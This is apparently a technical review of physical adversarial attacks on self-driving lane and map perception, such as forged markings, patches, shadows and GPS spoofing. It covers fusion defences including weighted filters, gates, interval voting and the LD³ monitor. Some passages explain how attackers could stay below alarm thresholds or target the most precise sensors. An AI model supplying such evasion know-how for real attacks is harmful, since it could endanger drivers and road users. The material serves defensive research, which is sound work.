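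Two networks can also interpret the same picture differently. In a test with a moving car, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used a printed stop sign patterned to defeat an object detector. The pattern fooled the detector at 25 m and 20 m, but a separate network that outlines objects pixel by pixel still found the sign, and the disagreement exposed the attack. The pattern targeted only the detector, which is the easiest case for the defence.

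The comparable figure for lanes is less encouraging. When Sato and colleagues optimised a dirty-road patch against one version of openpilot's lane detector and tried it on another, it worked in 63% of cases on average. A second network would therefore have given a conflicting result in only about 37% of cases. Networks from different companies might share fewer weaknesses, but an attacker can also optimise a patch against more than one network. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches optimised against two object detectors together also substantially degraded detectors not used in the optimisation.

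Very different network designs don't remove the problem either. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, compared four lane networks. SCNN classifies every pixel, UltraFast picks one point per image row for each line, PolyLaneNet fits a curve directly, and LaneATT adjusts straight template lines. They attacked each network separately in 60 scenarios built from 30 recorded clips. The table gives the share of lane points that each network placed within 20 pixels of their true positions.

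| Network | No attack | Patch made with full access to the network | Patch made only by querying the network | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 51% | 87% | 78% |
| SCNN | 89% | 58% | 86% | 72% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 36% | 83% | 58% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 53% | 65% | 68% |

All four networks lost accuracy under every attack. Sato and Chen found that the most robust network by this measure could be the least robust once its output steered a simulated car, so the scores do not rank the networks by safety. A detector can be off by more than 20 pixels and still report lines parallel to the true ones, which keeps the car roughly on course.

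A patch exploits a quirk of one network that another may not share. But every lane network learns to find clean white lines, so two good networks should both report a drawn one, and their agreement is no evidence that the line belongs there.

### A patch seen from three angles

A second camera views a patch from a different angle, which affects how well the patch works. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023) tested this in a laboratory with object detectors. They put three webcams in a row, 70 cm apart, and showed patches on a screen 1 to 2 m away. Each camera fed its own copy of the same detector.

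Several cameras gave some protection. Of the patches made with an established method, 51% fooled at least one camera, and fewer fooled all three. When the researchers placed such patches on a virtual billboard and turned it to random angles, the share of person-imitating patches that fooled all three cameras fell from 48% to 3%. The researchers' own method, which optimised patches for three viewpoints, raised the share that fooled at least one camera to 71% and produced 11% more patches that fooled all three, so the protection shrinks once an attacker plans for several cameras.

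The laboratory angles were also much larger than those on a road. The outer webcams viewed the screen from about 35° off centre at 1 m and about 19° at 2 m. Two forward cameras 0.3 m apart view a patch 20 m ahead from directions less than 1° apart, so their pictures of it are nearly identical. Even with 1.4 m between them, the difference is only 4°. The difference in angle should therefore help forward cameras on a car much less than it helped the webcams. A side camera views the patch from a very different angle, but only once the car has almost reached it.

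### Shadows and wet roads in every view

Marks and shadows that don't look like lane lines can still mislead a map network. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, searched for changes to a road's appearance, but not its layout, that mislead MapTR. They used an image generator trained on driving scenes to redraw all six nuScenes camera views with different shadows, wet patches or surface textures, and kept the versions that degraded the map most.

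In 100 scenes, the number of road boundaries that MapTR detected fell from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene, a loss of 57.7%. In 52% of those scenes, planning software then drew a path across a real boundary. In another experiment, the edits added an average of 1.88 false boundaries per scene. A printed roadside patch from earlier work removed only 19.2% of boundaries and added none. A median filter, which smooths out isolated pixels, restored 35.7% of the boundaries lost to the redrawn scenes, compared with 80.7% of those lost to pixel noise.

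Wang and colleagues also report that 96% of planned paths became worse, but they counted any increase in the planner's cost, however small. The roadside patch made 95% of paths worse by the same measure, so the 96% figure is weak evidence of danger.

The search did not force the edits to agree between cameras, so a shadow in the front view need not continue into the front-left view. Wang and colleagues argue that the changes came out consistent anyway, because all six views contribute to one map. If some did not, comparing overlapping cameras could catch them. A real shadow would always be consistent across cameras, but the sun's position and the object casting it would limit its shape. The experiments don't show how many of the successful edits could exist under those limits.

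In a small outdoor test presented as a proof of concept, Wang and colleagues chalked rough outlines of two of the edits on a private road and drove over them in a Tesla Model 3 with a 360° camera on the roof. In one pass, MapTR failed to detect the divider in the middle of the road but still detected the road boundaries, which were the intended target. In the other, it reported a pedestrian crossing and a fragment of boundary that did not exist. The test had no separate viewpoints to compare, because software cut all six views out of the single 360° recording, but flat chalk would have looked consistent from six real cameras as well.

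Even without an attack, MapTR missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 ordinary nuScenes samples, usually because it cut a line slightly short. Wang and colleagues suggest checking camera maps against lidar or radar, which shadows and wet-looking textures do not affect in the same way. Because MapTR errs so often, the false-alarm problem would arise in nearly every frame.

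## Combining separate lane estimates: weights, gates and votes

When lidar, a radar track of a guardrail or the path of a lead vehicle conflicts with the camera, the car still needs one lane to steer by. In estimate-level fusion, each source produces its own lane estimate and software combines them. Feature-level fusion, in which one neural network takes in all the sensor data, leaves no separate estimates to compare. The usual way to combine estimates is an average that gives more weight to the more precise ones. This works well when the errors are random, but a forged marking causes an error that isn't random.

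### A weighted average

Suppose two sources measure the same lateral offset and report z1 and z2, with typical errors (standard deviations) σ1 and σ2. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the best weights are the inverses of the variances:

z = (z1/σ1² + z2/σ2²) / (1/σ1² + 1/σ2²)

The variance of the result is 1 / (1/σ1² + 1/σ2²), which is smaller than either source's own.

If a camera has σ = 0.1 m and a lidar has σ = 0.2 m (both assumed values), inverse-variance weighting gives them weights of 100 and 25, so the camera has 80% of the total weight. If a forged marking makes the camera report that the lane has shifted 0.9 m to the left, while the lidar reports no shift, the combined estimate is a shift of 0.72 m. A car that follows this estimate uses up four-fifths of its 0.9 m margin. The formula also gives the estimate a standard deviation of 0.09 m, lower than either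 sensor's, although the estimate is wrong by eight times that amount.

The weights reflect how precise each sensor is on ordinary roads, not how easily someone can deceive it, so if forged markings deceive the more precise sensor, the combined estimate shifts toward the forged lane.

### Averaging over time

A lane-keeping system has a new camera frame many times a second, and the lane changes little between frames. A recursive filter makes use of this by combining each new reading with the estimate it already has. The Kalman filter, the standard example, first predicts the lane from the last estimate and the car's own motion, and increases the variance P to allow for changes since then. It then takes a new reading z with variance R and computes

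K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K · (z − prediction)

new variance = (1 − K) · P

K, called the gain, is the inverse-variance weight of the new reading against everything before it.

A forged marking moves the estimate faster when the filter allows more change between frames. With a camera error of 0.1 m and an allowance of 1 cm per frame, the gain K settles at about 0.095. A steady false shift of 0.9 m then moves the estimate by 0.57 m in ten frames and 0.78 m in twenty. With an allowance of 10 cm per frame, K is 0.62, and the estimate moves by 85% of the shift in two frames. A slow filter delays the effect of the forgery by a second or two, but it also responds late to real bends.

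The filter's calculated uncertainty shrinks as it takes in more frames because the calculation treats errors in different frames as independent. A forged marking causes the same error in every frame, so the calculated uncertainty shrinks even though the error remains.

### The Chalmers road-geometry filter

Hammarstrand, Fatemi and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg built a full system of this kind, described in *Long-range road geometry estimation using moving vehicles and road-side observations*. The system estimates the shape of a highway up to 200 m ahead from the camera's lane lines, the headings of vehicles ahead, and radar echoes from the roadside.

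A cubic polynomial describes a road well up to about 60 m, but in simulations its errors built up with distance. Small errors in its higher coefficients can also cause large errors in the lower ones when software fuses them. The filter therefore divides the road into 50 m segments. Curvature changes at a steady rate within each segment, and neighbouring segments share the same position, heading and curvature where they meet. In the same simulations, this model stayed within about 1 cm of the exact curve. The filter also uses four points along each of the camera's lane lines as its measurements, instead of fusing the camera's coefficients directly.

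The software has to work out which radar echoes come from a guardrail. It searches for smooth curves that pass through many echoes and keeps several hypotheses about which echoes belong to the left barrier, the right barrier or neither. It updates its estimate of the road under each hypothesis, weights each result by the hypothesis's probability and merges them. Guardrail posts stand at regular intervals, so hypotheses with evenly spaced echoes score higher.

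Hammarstrand and colleagues tested the filter on recorded drives and counted how often the estimated road was within half a lane width (1.75 m) of the true one. On highways that ranged from straight to winding, the estimate was that close 97% of the time at 100 m and 72% at 200 m. On a very winding mountain highway, it was that close 63% of the time at 200 m. Combining all three kinds of evidence gave the smallest errors on the first set of drives, and barriers helped most on curvy roads.

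The mountain figure excludes drives with tunnels. Concrete tunnel walls reflected the radar signal and produced persistent echoes that seemed to lie on the road, which sharply increased the errors. The code also took 103 milliseconds on a 2011 laptop to process each set of stationary echoes, but a new set arrived every 25 milliseconds.

An error of 1.75 m is nearly twice the car's margin, but an estimate with that error at 100 m would still expose a false bend, because a bend with a radius of 500 m departs from a straight road by 10 m at that distance. It is unknown whether the radar and the traffic could do this by themselves, because every published combination included the camera's lane lines. The filter can't start until the camera has found both lines.

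### What a forged marking would do to it

Nobody has tested the Chalmers filter on a forged marking, but its published settings allow some predictions. Close to the car, the estimate depends almost entirely on the camera. The filter assumes an error of under 2 cm for a lane point beside the car, but allows the lane's offset to change by about 0.4 m per step. The gain is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.0003), or 99.8%, so a false offset would enter the estimate almost in full and almost at once. The barrier would not prevent this, because the filter also allows the distance between lane and barrier to vary by about 1 m per step.

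A false bend should have less effect on the combined estimate. The assumed error of a camera lane point grows by 10 cm for every metre of distance, reaching 5 m at 50 m, while the assumed sideways error of a guardrail echo is 1 m at any distance. Where there is a guardrail, its echoes should therefore outweigh the camera's lane points far ahead.

On a road without guardrails, the Chalmers filter would have to rely on the vehicles ahead to counter forged markings. It drops any vehicle whose heading differs from the road's by more than 2.25 standard deviations, on the assumption that the vehicle is leaving its lane. That limit is 5.3° at 40 m and 6.0° at 60 m. If the filter had already adopted a false bend of 500 m radius, a vehicle driving straight on would be 4.6° off at 40 m and would still count, but at 60 m it would be 6.9° off and the filter would discard it. The best evidence against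 the forgery would then be lost, as in the joint filter of Schön and colleagues. The Chalmers filter applies no such gate to the lane lines.

*Bayesian road estimation using on-board sensors* (García-Fernández, Hammarstrand and colleagues, 2014) describes the group's earlier version, which has the same basic inputs. The researchers acknowledge that the sensor supplier's software had already filtered the readings, so successive readings were not independent. They had no access to the software's details and treated the readings as independent. Fusion still improved the road estimate considerably. The assumption does more harm in a check against forgery, because the vehicle positions came from a combined radar and camera unit and were not fully separate from the camera.

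### A tracker built for a car's own computer

Camera suppliers sell carmakers units that output lane lines rather than images, which suits estimate-level fusion. *Multisensor Tracking of Lane Boundaries based on Smart Sensor Fusion*, by Camarda, Davoine and colleagues, describes a tracker for such units, written in C to run on the modest processors in production cars. The work was a project of Renault and the Université de Technologie de Compiègne. The tracker represents each lane boundary as a row of points and updates each point with its own Kalman filter.

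The test car had a front camera with a range of 120 m and a ring of four cameras with a range of 20 m. Together they delivered about 50 updates a second. On a mapped stretch of the A86 motorway near Paris, fusion reduced the error in the right-hand line within 10 m of the car from 14.2 to 11.3 cm, and in the left-hand line from 7.8 to 7.6 cm. Most of the remaining error was a constant offset of 6 to 13 cm, which Camarda and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between their map and the car's positioning system.

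Every source in this experiment was a camera, so the experiment offers no independent evidence about a mark on the road. The design accepts any sensor that outputs lane lines, so a lidar unit could replace the camera ring. However, the tracker starts a new boundary whenever a line lies too far from every tracked boundary. That rule would need to change, because it picks up real lanes but would also pick up forged lines.

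### One spoofed source against several honest ones

The clearest evidence that one corrupted source can overpower a weighted filter comes from driverless cars that find their position on a map, typically by fusing GPS, lidar and inertial sensors. *Drift with Devil* (2020) showed that GPS spoofing alone, the transmission of fake satellite signals, can take over the fused position when the other sources are noisy or inaccurate. Engineers had long regarded fusion as a defence against spoofing.

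In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) reproduced the attack on recorded sensor data with the positioning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. On each of four drives, at least 98% of attempts reached the target sideways error of 1.3 m on local roads or 1.9 m on highways, even though the lidar was working and nobody interfered with it.

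The LD³ defense uses camera lane detection to check the fused position, whereas a lane-keeping car needs the fused position to check its camera lane detection. Both checks make the same comparison, so the method and its results are useful in either direction.

### A gate between two sources

A gate can also compare two sources before anything averages them. The usual measure is the squared difference divided by the sum of the variances:

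d² = (z1 − z2)² / (σ1² + σ2²)

If both sources are working and their errors follow a normal distribution, d² exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. The table applies this threshold to the camera from the earlier example, with a forged shift of 0.9 m and an assumed error of 0.5 m for the road edge.

| Compared with | σ | d² | Outcome | Largest shift that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0.2 m | 0.81 / 0.05 = 16.2 | Flagged | 0.44 m |
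| Road edge | 0.5 m | 0.81 / 0.26 = 3.1 | Passes | 1.0 m |

When lidar is the second source, the gate detects the forgery while the car still has more than half of its 0.9 m margin. When the road edge is the second source, the gate can pass a shift larger than that margin, so the car could cross its line without an alarm. To flag a 0.9 m shift at this threshold, the second source's error must be below about 0.45 m.

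These outcomes leave out noise in the individual readings. With noise, the lidar comparison would flag the 0.9 m shift in about 98% of checks, and the road-edge comparison in about 42%. Repeated road-edge checks are therefore still of some use if the software can combine them.

A filter can also gate new camera readings, rejecting any that differ too much from its own prediction. This catches a lane that suddenly jumps sideways. It works much less well against a false lane that starts in the right place and diverges gradually, because each accepted reading shifts the prediction slightly toward the false lane.

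### One false alarm a second

At a 5% threshold, a system that checks 20 times a second would raise about one false alarm a second if the checks were independent. A constant error makes this worse. If the lidar sits slightly crooked and reads 0.1 m to one side, false alarms rise from 5% to about 7% of checks.

Raising the threshold alone doesn't solve the problem. Limiting false alarms to one an hour, or one in 72,000 checks, requires a d² threshold of about 18.9. The lidar comparison would then pass shifts of up to 0.97 m, including the 0.9 m forgery, whose d² is 16.2.

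Averaging the differences before testing them works better. The average of ten consecutive differences has a third of the random error of a single one, about 0.07 m, so a limit of about 0.27 m gives one false alarm an hour. Averaging adds half a second of delay, during which a car at 30 m/s on a false bend of 500 m radius drifts 0.23 m. A constant error, such as one from a crooked mounting, would make the real limit somewhat higher.

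LD³ uses a cumulative sum, the same type of test that Schön and colleagues used to spot lane changes. It converts the fused position and the camera's lane lines into distances from the lane centre, subtracts one from the other, and updates a running total about 20 times a second:

S = max(0, previous S + |difference| − 0.6 m)

The alarm triggers when S exceeds 0.1 m. A difference of 0.9 m triggers it on the first check, and a steady difference of 0.65 m triggers it on the third. A steady difference of 0.6 m or less never triggers it.

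Shen and colleagues replayed 562 attacks on recordings of real drives, 170 of them with snow on the road. The test detected every attack and raised no false alarms on the same drives without an attack. The average sideways error at detection was below 0.5 m. In two highway cases, the error grew so quickly between checks that it came close to 0.7 m, the error at which the vehicle touches the lane line.

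The false-alarm rate of zero calls for caution because the researchers chose the 0.6 m and 0.1 m settings on these same recordings, after finding that the two sources never differed by 0.6 m in normal driving. They got the same perfect score on a separate 25 km drive at night, but 25 km without a false alarm could still mean a true rate of about one every 8 km, by the usual statistical rule for zero events. Drivers would not tolerate that rate. The attacked recordings were also partly synthetic, since the researchers added the expected sideways movement to lane readings from normal driving.

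An attacker who knows the settings can stay below the alarm threshold. Shen and colleagues calculated that such an attacker could move the vehicle by up to 0.7 m, or by 0.99 m if the lane detector makes an average-sized error in the attacker's favor. A rare, very large error would raise this to 1.29 m. They consider the required knowledge and timing unrealistic.

This coverage estimate does not apply to forged markings. Only 15 of 1,813 GPS spoofing attempts reached their goal on stretches without lane lines, where the camera can't check anything, because a GPS attacker can't choose when the fusion fails. Someone who forges a marking can choose the place, as in the sticker attack at the crossroads.

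### Three sources and a vote

If the camera and the lidar differ by 0.9 m, d² is 16.2 whichever of them is wrong. A third source can identify the wrong one if it is precise enough and the same forgery has not corrupted it.

Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, worked out a general method for industrial control systems. Each sensor reports an interval, and a sensor is faulty if its interval does not contain the true value. With n sensors, of which at most f are faulty, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The method therefore finds the lowest and highest points that lie in at least n − f intervals, and returns the range between them. Any sensor whose interval lies wholly outside that range must be faulty.

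In the running example, each source's interval extends two standard deviations on either side of its estimate. These intervals are not strict guarantees, since the true value would fall outside a working sensor's interval about 5% of the time. The camera's interval is 0.7 to 1.1 m, while the lidar and a third, equally precise source both give −0.4 to 0.4 m. With one fault allowed, the vote returns −0.4 to 0.4 m and identifies the camera as faulty because its interval lies outside that range.

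If the third source is the road edge, with an interval of −1.0 to 1.0 m, the vote cannot decide between the lidar and the camera. The edge's interval overlaps the lidar's from −0.4 to 0.4 m and the camera's from 0.7 to 1.0 m, so the result runs from −0.4 to 1.0 m and includes part of the camera's interval. Adding a fourth source with an interval as wide as the edge's does not change this, because it also overlaps both.

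A vote can tolerate only a limited number of faulty sensors. Marzullo proved that if fewer than half the sensors are faulty, the result is never wider than some sensor's interval, though that sensor may be faulty. If fewer than a third are faulty, the result is never wider than some correct sensor's interval. Tolerating one faulty sensor therefore takes at least three sensors, or four if the faulty one might report an absurdly wide interval. Once half the sensors are faulty, they can make the result arbitrarily wide.

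These limits on the number of faulty sensors assume that sensors fail independently. In a car with three cameras and a lidar, one painted line corrupts all three cameras in the same way, and the vote then identifies the lidar as faulty. Fresh reflective paint could corrupt the lidar as well, and these sensors would then outvote even a precise road-edge estimate. The vote should therefore count all the cameras as one source, and perhaps the cameras and lidar together when the marking is real paint.

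Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used proof-checking software to confirm that the result always contains the true value as long as the assumptions hold. He nevertheless prefers a later variant by Schmid and Schossmaier, in which small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the result. In the example, if the camera's interval starts at 1.00 m, it just touches the road-edge interval, and the result runs from −0.4 to 1.0 m. If it starts at 1.01 m, the result ends at 0.4 m. A controller that steered by the middle of the result would move its target 0.3 m sideways because of a 1 cm change in the camera's interval.

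### When the attacker picks the best sensor

Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, extended the method from accidental faults to deliberate attacks. Their attacker controls some of the sensors, knows the fusion method and tries to make the result as wide as possible without being detected. They show that taking over the least precise sensors does not increase the worst-case width, but taking over the most precise ones can produce the greatest possible width. They advise designers to protect the most precise sensors first. For lane keeping, that is probably the camera at short range, which forged markings are designed to deceive.

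Much of their paper concerns sensors that share a data network. An attacker who transmits last can see the other readings and choose a false one to fit, so they recommend that the most precise sensors transmit first. Someone who forges a road marking can't adjust it to fit what the lidar has just measured, and is therefore a weaker attacker than the one they consider. They also use the car's known motion to carry earlier results forward. This never widens the interval and often narrows it, which would help with an imprecise source such as the road edge.

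Ivanov and colleagues use the resulting interval as a safety test. The system raises a flag if the interval contains any dangerous value, even when the vote is undecided and the system can't identify the faulty sensor. With the forgery, the camera, lidar and road edge together give an interval of −0.4 to 1.0 m. This includes 0.9 m, where the wheels reach the line, so the system raises a flag. Without the forgery, the camera's interval is −0.2 to 0.2 m and the combined interval is −0.4 to 0.4 m, so the system raises no flag.

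Sensors also fail briefly for harmless reasons, as when spray hides the paint from a lidar for a few scans. Park, Ivanov and colleagues model each sensor's normal short faults, then compare the sensors in pairs to find inconsistencies that such faults can't explain. They tested the method on data from an unmanned ground vehicle.

### Monitors that compare distance

Some published monitors compare cameras with a lidar directly, but they compare distances to objects, not the positions of lane lines. In *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compute one distance map from a pair of cameras and another from the lidar, then look for places where the two differ. Two cameras and a lidar are enough to detect an attack, but identifying the attacked sensor takes at least three cameras and a lidar, the same total of four sensors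 as in Marzullo's harder case.

*Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) also reports results for this approach. The researchers simulated attacks on KITTI, a public driving dataset, by adding bright laser spots to the camera images and fake objects to the lidar data. The detection rate for lidar attacks was nearly 100% when the fake object was 1.5 m wide. For camera attacks, it was above 90% when the bright spot covered about 24% of the image, but low when the spot covered 5 to 15%. The researchers note that these smaller spots barely affected object detection.

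Lane detection may be more vulnerable to small spots. In a 1,280 by 720 pixel image from a camera 1.4 m above the road with a 50° field of view, the whole lane beyond 20 m fills about 1.3% of the pixels, so a spot far too small for this monitor to detect could cover it.

Paint, tape, a printed patch or a shadow would not trigger the monitor, because they don't change the distance to the road. A monitor for forged markings has to compare lane positions, as LD³ does.

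### After the alarm

Detecting an attack does little good if the car keeps steering by the corrupted estimate. Shen and colleagues tested a simple response in which the vehicle braked hard but kept using its usual position source. On one highway recording, the monitor detected every attack, but more than 75% still reached their target. Stopping from highway speed took about seven seconds, and the error kept growing during that time.

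LD³ also stops in its lane, at a deceleration of 4 m/s², but it combines the two sources differently to steer. It discounts their stated precision by an adjustable amount and gives less weight to whichever source has recently reported the larger distance from the lane centre. It sets each source's variance in proportion to the square root of the ratio between that source's accumulated distance and the other's. If one source has reported 0.9 m and the other 0.1 m, the square roots are 3 and 1/3, so the weights are 10% and 90% and the combined estimate is 0.18 m. The ordinary weights from the earlier example would give 0.74 m.

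The rule penalises whichever source would push the car out of its lane. Shen and colleagues report that the vehicle also stopped safely under a published attack on camera lane detection, the case closest to a forged marking. The rule would fail, however, in a lane-keeping car that reacted too late. Once such a car has followed a false lane, the camera estimate puts it in the centre and the lidar estimate puts it 0.9 m off, so the rule would give most of the weight to the camera.

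In the recorded attacks, the vehicle always ended up inside its lane, though in four highway cases it touched or crossed the line on the way. The researchers also ran LD³ on a full-size test vehicle in a car park, at 2 and 4 m/s. With LD³, the vehicle strayed by at most 0.36 m on average and stopped within 0.1 m of the centre. Without it, the vehicle strayed by more than 2 m before an operator stopped it. The lane lines in these runs came from the map, not a camera.

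Researchers disagree about whether stopping in the lane is an acceptable outcome. Shen and colleagues argue that following drivers who keep a proper distance can stop in time, and that leaving the lane is much worse. *Drift with Devil* counts a car stranded in the middle of a highway as a success for the attacker and favors correcting the estimate and driving on, but concedes that the correction would also rely on sensor fusion and have the same weakness. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) use such a correction in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*. Once their monitor detects GPS spoofing, a filter that fuses several sources keeps the car's position accurate. They tested it in a simulator and on public driving data. Their monitor identifies the suspect source, which a comparison of camera and lidar does not do.

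A Level 2 car has a driver, so it can hand over control instead of stopping. But an average driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, and a car at 30 m/s covers 75 m in that time. A false heading of one degree uses up the margin in 1.7 seconds, so the car must stop following the camera before the driver has reacted.

When the sources disagree, the car could hold the last lane on which they agreed. On a straight road, a heading error of 0.2° would move it only 0.26 m sideways in 75 m. But if the road really bends, with a radius of 500 m, the car would end up 5.6 m off course over that distance. Predicting the car's path from its steering commands can't replace seeing the road. A model that Shen and colleagues tested was wrong by 1.08 m after one second on a winding local road. Lidar or a guardrail track could supply the shape of the road for those 75 m. But the car would then be steering by the source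 that had disagreed with its camera, and if a fault in that source caused the alarm, the car would leave a lane that the camera had measured correctly.

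## Networks that fuse camera and lidar, and attacks through the camera alone

Feature-level fusion combines camera and lidar data in a single neural network, so it doesn't produce the separate lane estimate from each source that gates and votes need. Any protection against a forged marking has to come from how the network combines the data.

### From pixels and points to one map

Networks for online map construction mostly follow the same steps. First, an image encoder turns each camera picture into a coarse grid of features. Each feature is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that describes a small part of the picture, such as an edge, a bright stripe or a patch of grass. Training determines what each number means.

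The network then places these features on a grid of ground squares seen from above. To do this it must estimate distance, because a pixel gives only a direction. *BEVFusion* (2022), a design for detecting objects, estimates a probability for each of a fixed set of distances. The network spreads the feature along the pixel's line of sight in those proportions. If it assigns 70% to 20 m and 30% to 21 m, the square at 20 m receives 0.7 times the feature and the square at 21 m receives 0.3 times. The network then adds up all the features that land in each square.

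The lidar branch doesn't need such an estimate because every lidar point already has a position. Software sorts the points into cells, and a smaller network summarises the heights and intensities in each cell as another list of numbers.

Both grids now cover the same piece of road, and the network can combine them square by square. The simplest method joins the two lists and passes them through layers of learned weights. If c is the camera's list for one square and v is the lidar's, the first layer computes

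f = φ(A·c + B·v + b)

where A and B are tables of learned weights, b is a list of learned constants, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. *ReSMap* (2026) lists three other families of designs, which use learned gates, attention (a way for one set of features to select the relevant parts of another) or learned routing between sensors. A typical learned gate computes a weight w between 0 and 1 for each square and mixes the lists as w·c + (1 − w)·v. Despite the name, it blends the two sensors and never rejects a measurement, unlike the gates that compare separate lane estimates.

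Finally, a decoder produces the map from a fixed number of slots, called queries, each of which can become one lane divider, road boundary or pedestrian crossing. Each query collects features from the combined grid, exchanges information with the other queries, and outputs a type and a row of points, usually 20.

Some lane detectors do not use the shared grid. *Anchor3DLane++* (2024) starts from template lines in three-dimensional space, called anchors. It projects points along each anchor into the image and lidar features, then uses the combined features to score the anchor and adjust its shape. An anchor along a shadow would collect strong image features and weak lidar features, and the learned weights would determine whether the detector reports a lane there.

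Both designs combine camera and lidar information before the network reports any line, so the output does not show which sensor supplied the evidence for that line.

### The gain on undisturbed roads

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* reports results for GeMap, a map network, with and without lidar on 100 nuScenes frames of asymmetric roads, such as forks. The TwinIR study later reused these frames. The results are average precision scores, which, like F1 scores, reflect both precision and recall.

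| GeMap, undisturbed frames | Cameras alone | Cameras and lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Lane dividers | 71.4% | 76.1% |
| Road boundaries | 58.0% | 60.6% |
| Average over all types, with crossings | 63.2% | 65.6% |

Adding lidar raised average precision by only a few points. Average precision is a coarse measure for lane keeping. A predicted element counts as correct if its average distance from the true one is below a threshold, usually 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m for these networks. A divider drawn 1 m out of place therefore passes at the 1.5 m threshold, although a car that followed it would exceed its 0.9 m margin.

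### Why the output can depend on the camera

Lane paint differs from the surrounding road mainly in colour and texture, which cameras record in detail. *CoBEVFusion* (2023), a design for sharing fused sensor data between vehicles, calls the texture in camera images critical for detecting lanes and drivable areas.

The lidar in the training data can be much sparser than the lidars in the earlier lane studies. The cars that recorded nuScenes carried a 32-beam lidar with about 1.3° between beams. If the lidar is 1.8 m above the road and one beam lands 20 m ahead, the next lands nearly 27 m ahead. In a single scan, most ground squares at that distance contain no lidar point. Stacking several scans fills some of the gaps.

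With such data, a well-trained network should give little weight to a line that is missing from the lidar. Suppose the camera features show a line in 95% of the squares that contain one and in 2% of those that don't. Suppose the lidar features show a line in 50% of the squares that contain one and in 5% of those that don't. These rates are assumptions, as is the independence of the two sensors' errors. The combination "camera shows a line, lidar doesn't" is then

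(0.95 × 0.50) / (0.02 × 0.95) = 25

times as likely on a real line as on bare road. If real lines and bare road are equally common among the squares in question, the line is real with a probability of 25/26, or 96%. The network is right to report it, because on ordinary roads the usual explanation is that the lidar missed some paint.

A lane-shaped shadow would produce the same two inputs, and the network would report a line there too. Ordinary training does not correct this, because the training roads contain few or no forged markings, and a network that relies on the camera scores well on those roads.

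Networks also don't always use their inputs as their designers intended. Gunn, Lenyk and colleagues (2023), in *Lift-Attend-Splat*, examined object detectors that estimate distance from camera images before adding lidar, and found that removing the distance estimate did not substantially reduce accuracy. A network diagram that includes lidar therefore doesn't show how much the lidar affects the output.

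### Taking one sensor away

Removing a sensor is the most direct way to measure how much a fused network depends on it. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) tested fused map networks under 13 kinds of fault in the cameras, the lidar or both. With the lidar missing, average precision fell by 42.1% for MapTR and 41.5% for HIMap, another map network. Camera failures also seriously reduced performance, and faults in both sensors were worse than the same faults in either one.

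The 42% fall may overstate how much the lidar contributes. GeMap built for cameras alone scored only 2.4 points below the fused version on the asymmetric frames. That comparison mixes different networks and test scenes, but it suggests that much of the fall occurs because a network always trained with lidar has not learned to draw a map without it.

Removing the lidar also doesn't show what the network does when the lidar contradicts the camera. Removal takes away all of the lidar's information about curbs, distances and paint. A forged shadow leaves the lidar working, and the only sign of the forgery is that the lidar detects no paint at one spot, a sign the network has learned to discount. The same network could therefore fail without lidar and still draw a forged line when the lidar works perfectly. A better test would pair the camera images of one road with the lidar scan of another and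 record which road's lanes the network draws.

Some fused networks, such as the object detector built by Gunn and colleagues, change how they use camera features depending on which lidar features are available. This is sensible for a distant car that returns few points. A lane network that did the same would rely most on the camera far ahead, where there is little lidar data to contradict a forged marking.

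### A light and a board beside the road

*Asymmetry Vulnerability*, by Lou, Hu and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to an attack on lanes. The experiment exploited map networks' bias towards drawing both sides of the road alike. Without any disturbance, MapTR drew 31 of 100 asymmetric scenes as symmetric, and VectorMapNet, an older network, drew 60.

To find test frames, the researchers compared the curvature of the left and right boundaries in 2,095 nuScenes frames with complete boundaries. GPT-4o, an AI model that can interpret images, then removed false matches, leaving 407 frames, and the researchers sampled 100 of these. They edited the camera images to add either the glare of a roadside light or a patterned board at the roadside, and left the lidar data unchanged. Ordinary path-planning software then used the resulting map.

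As in the TwinIR study, the aim was either to make a turn look straight or to make it appear to start too early. For the first aim, the researchers counted the frames in which the planner could not reach at least one destination. For the second, they counted those in which a planned path crossed the real road boundary. The table gives the results for GeMap, and its last column shows how much of the increase disappeared when the network also had lidar.

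| Outcome | Disturbance | Cameras alone | Cameras and lidar | Increase removed by lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable destination | None | 19% | 15% | |
| | Light | 36% | 27% | 29% |
| | Board | 39% | 26% | 45% |
| Unsafe path | None | 10% | 10% | |
| | Light | 26% | 18% | 50% |
| | Board | 21% | 16% | 45% |

The light raised the share of unreachable destinations by 17 points with cameras alone and by 12 points with cameras and lidar, so lidar removed 29% of the increase. Lidar reduced the increase in all four comparisons, by 29% to 50%, even though nothing had interfered with the lidar. With 100 frames, these comparisons rest on differences of only five to nine frames, so the exact shares are uncertain.

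Average precision does not fully reflect this effect. When the light made turns appear early, the fused network's average precision for road boundaries fell only from 60.6% to 60.3%, but the share of unsafe paths rose from 10% to 18%. An error that barely changes average precision can still make a path unsafe if it lies where the car is about to drive.

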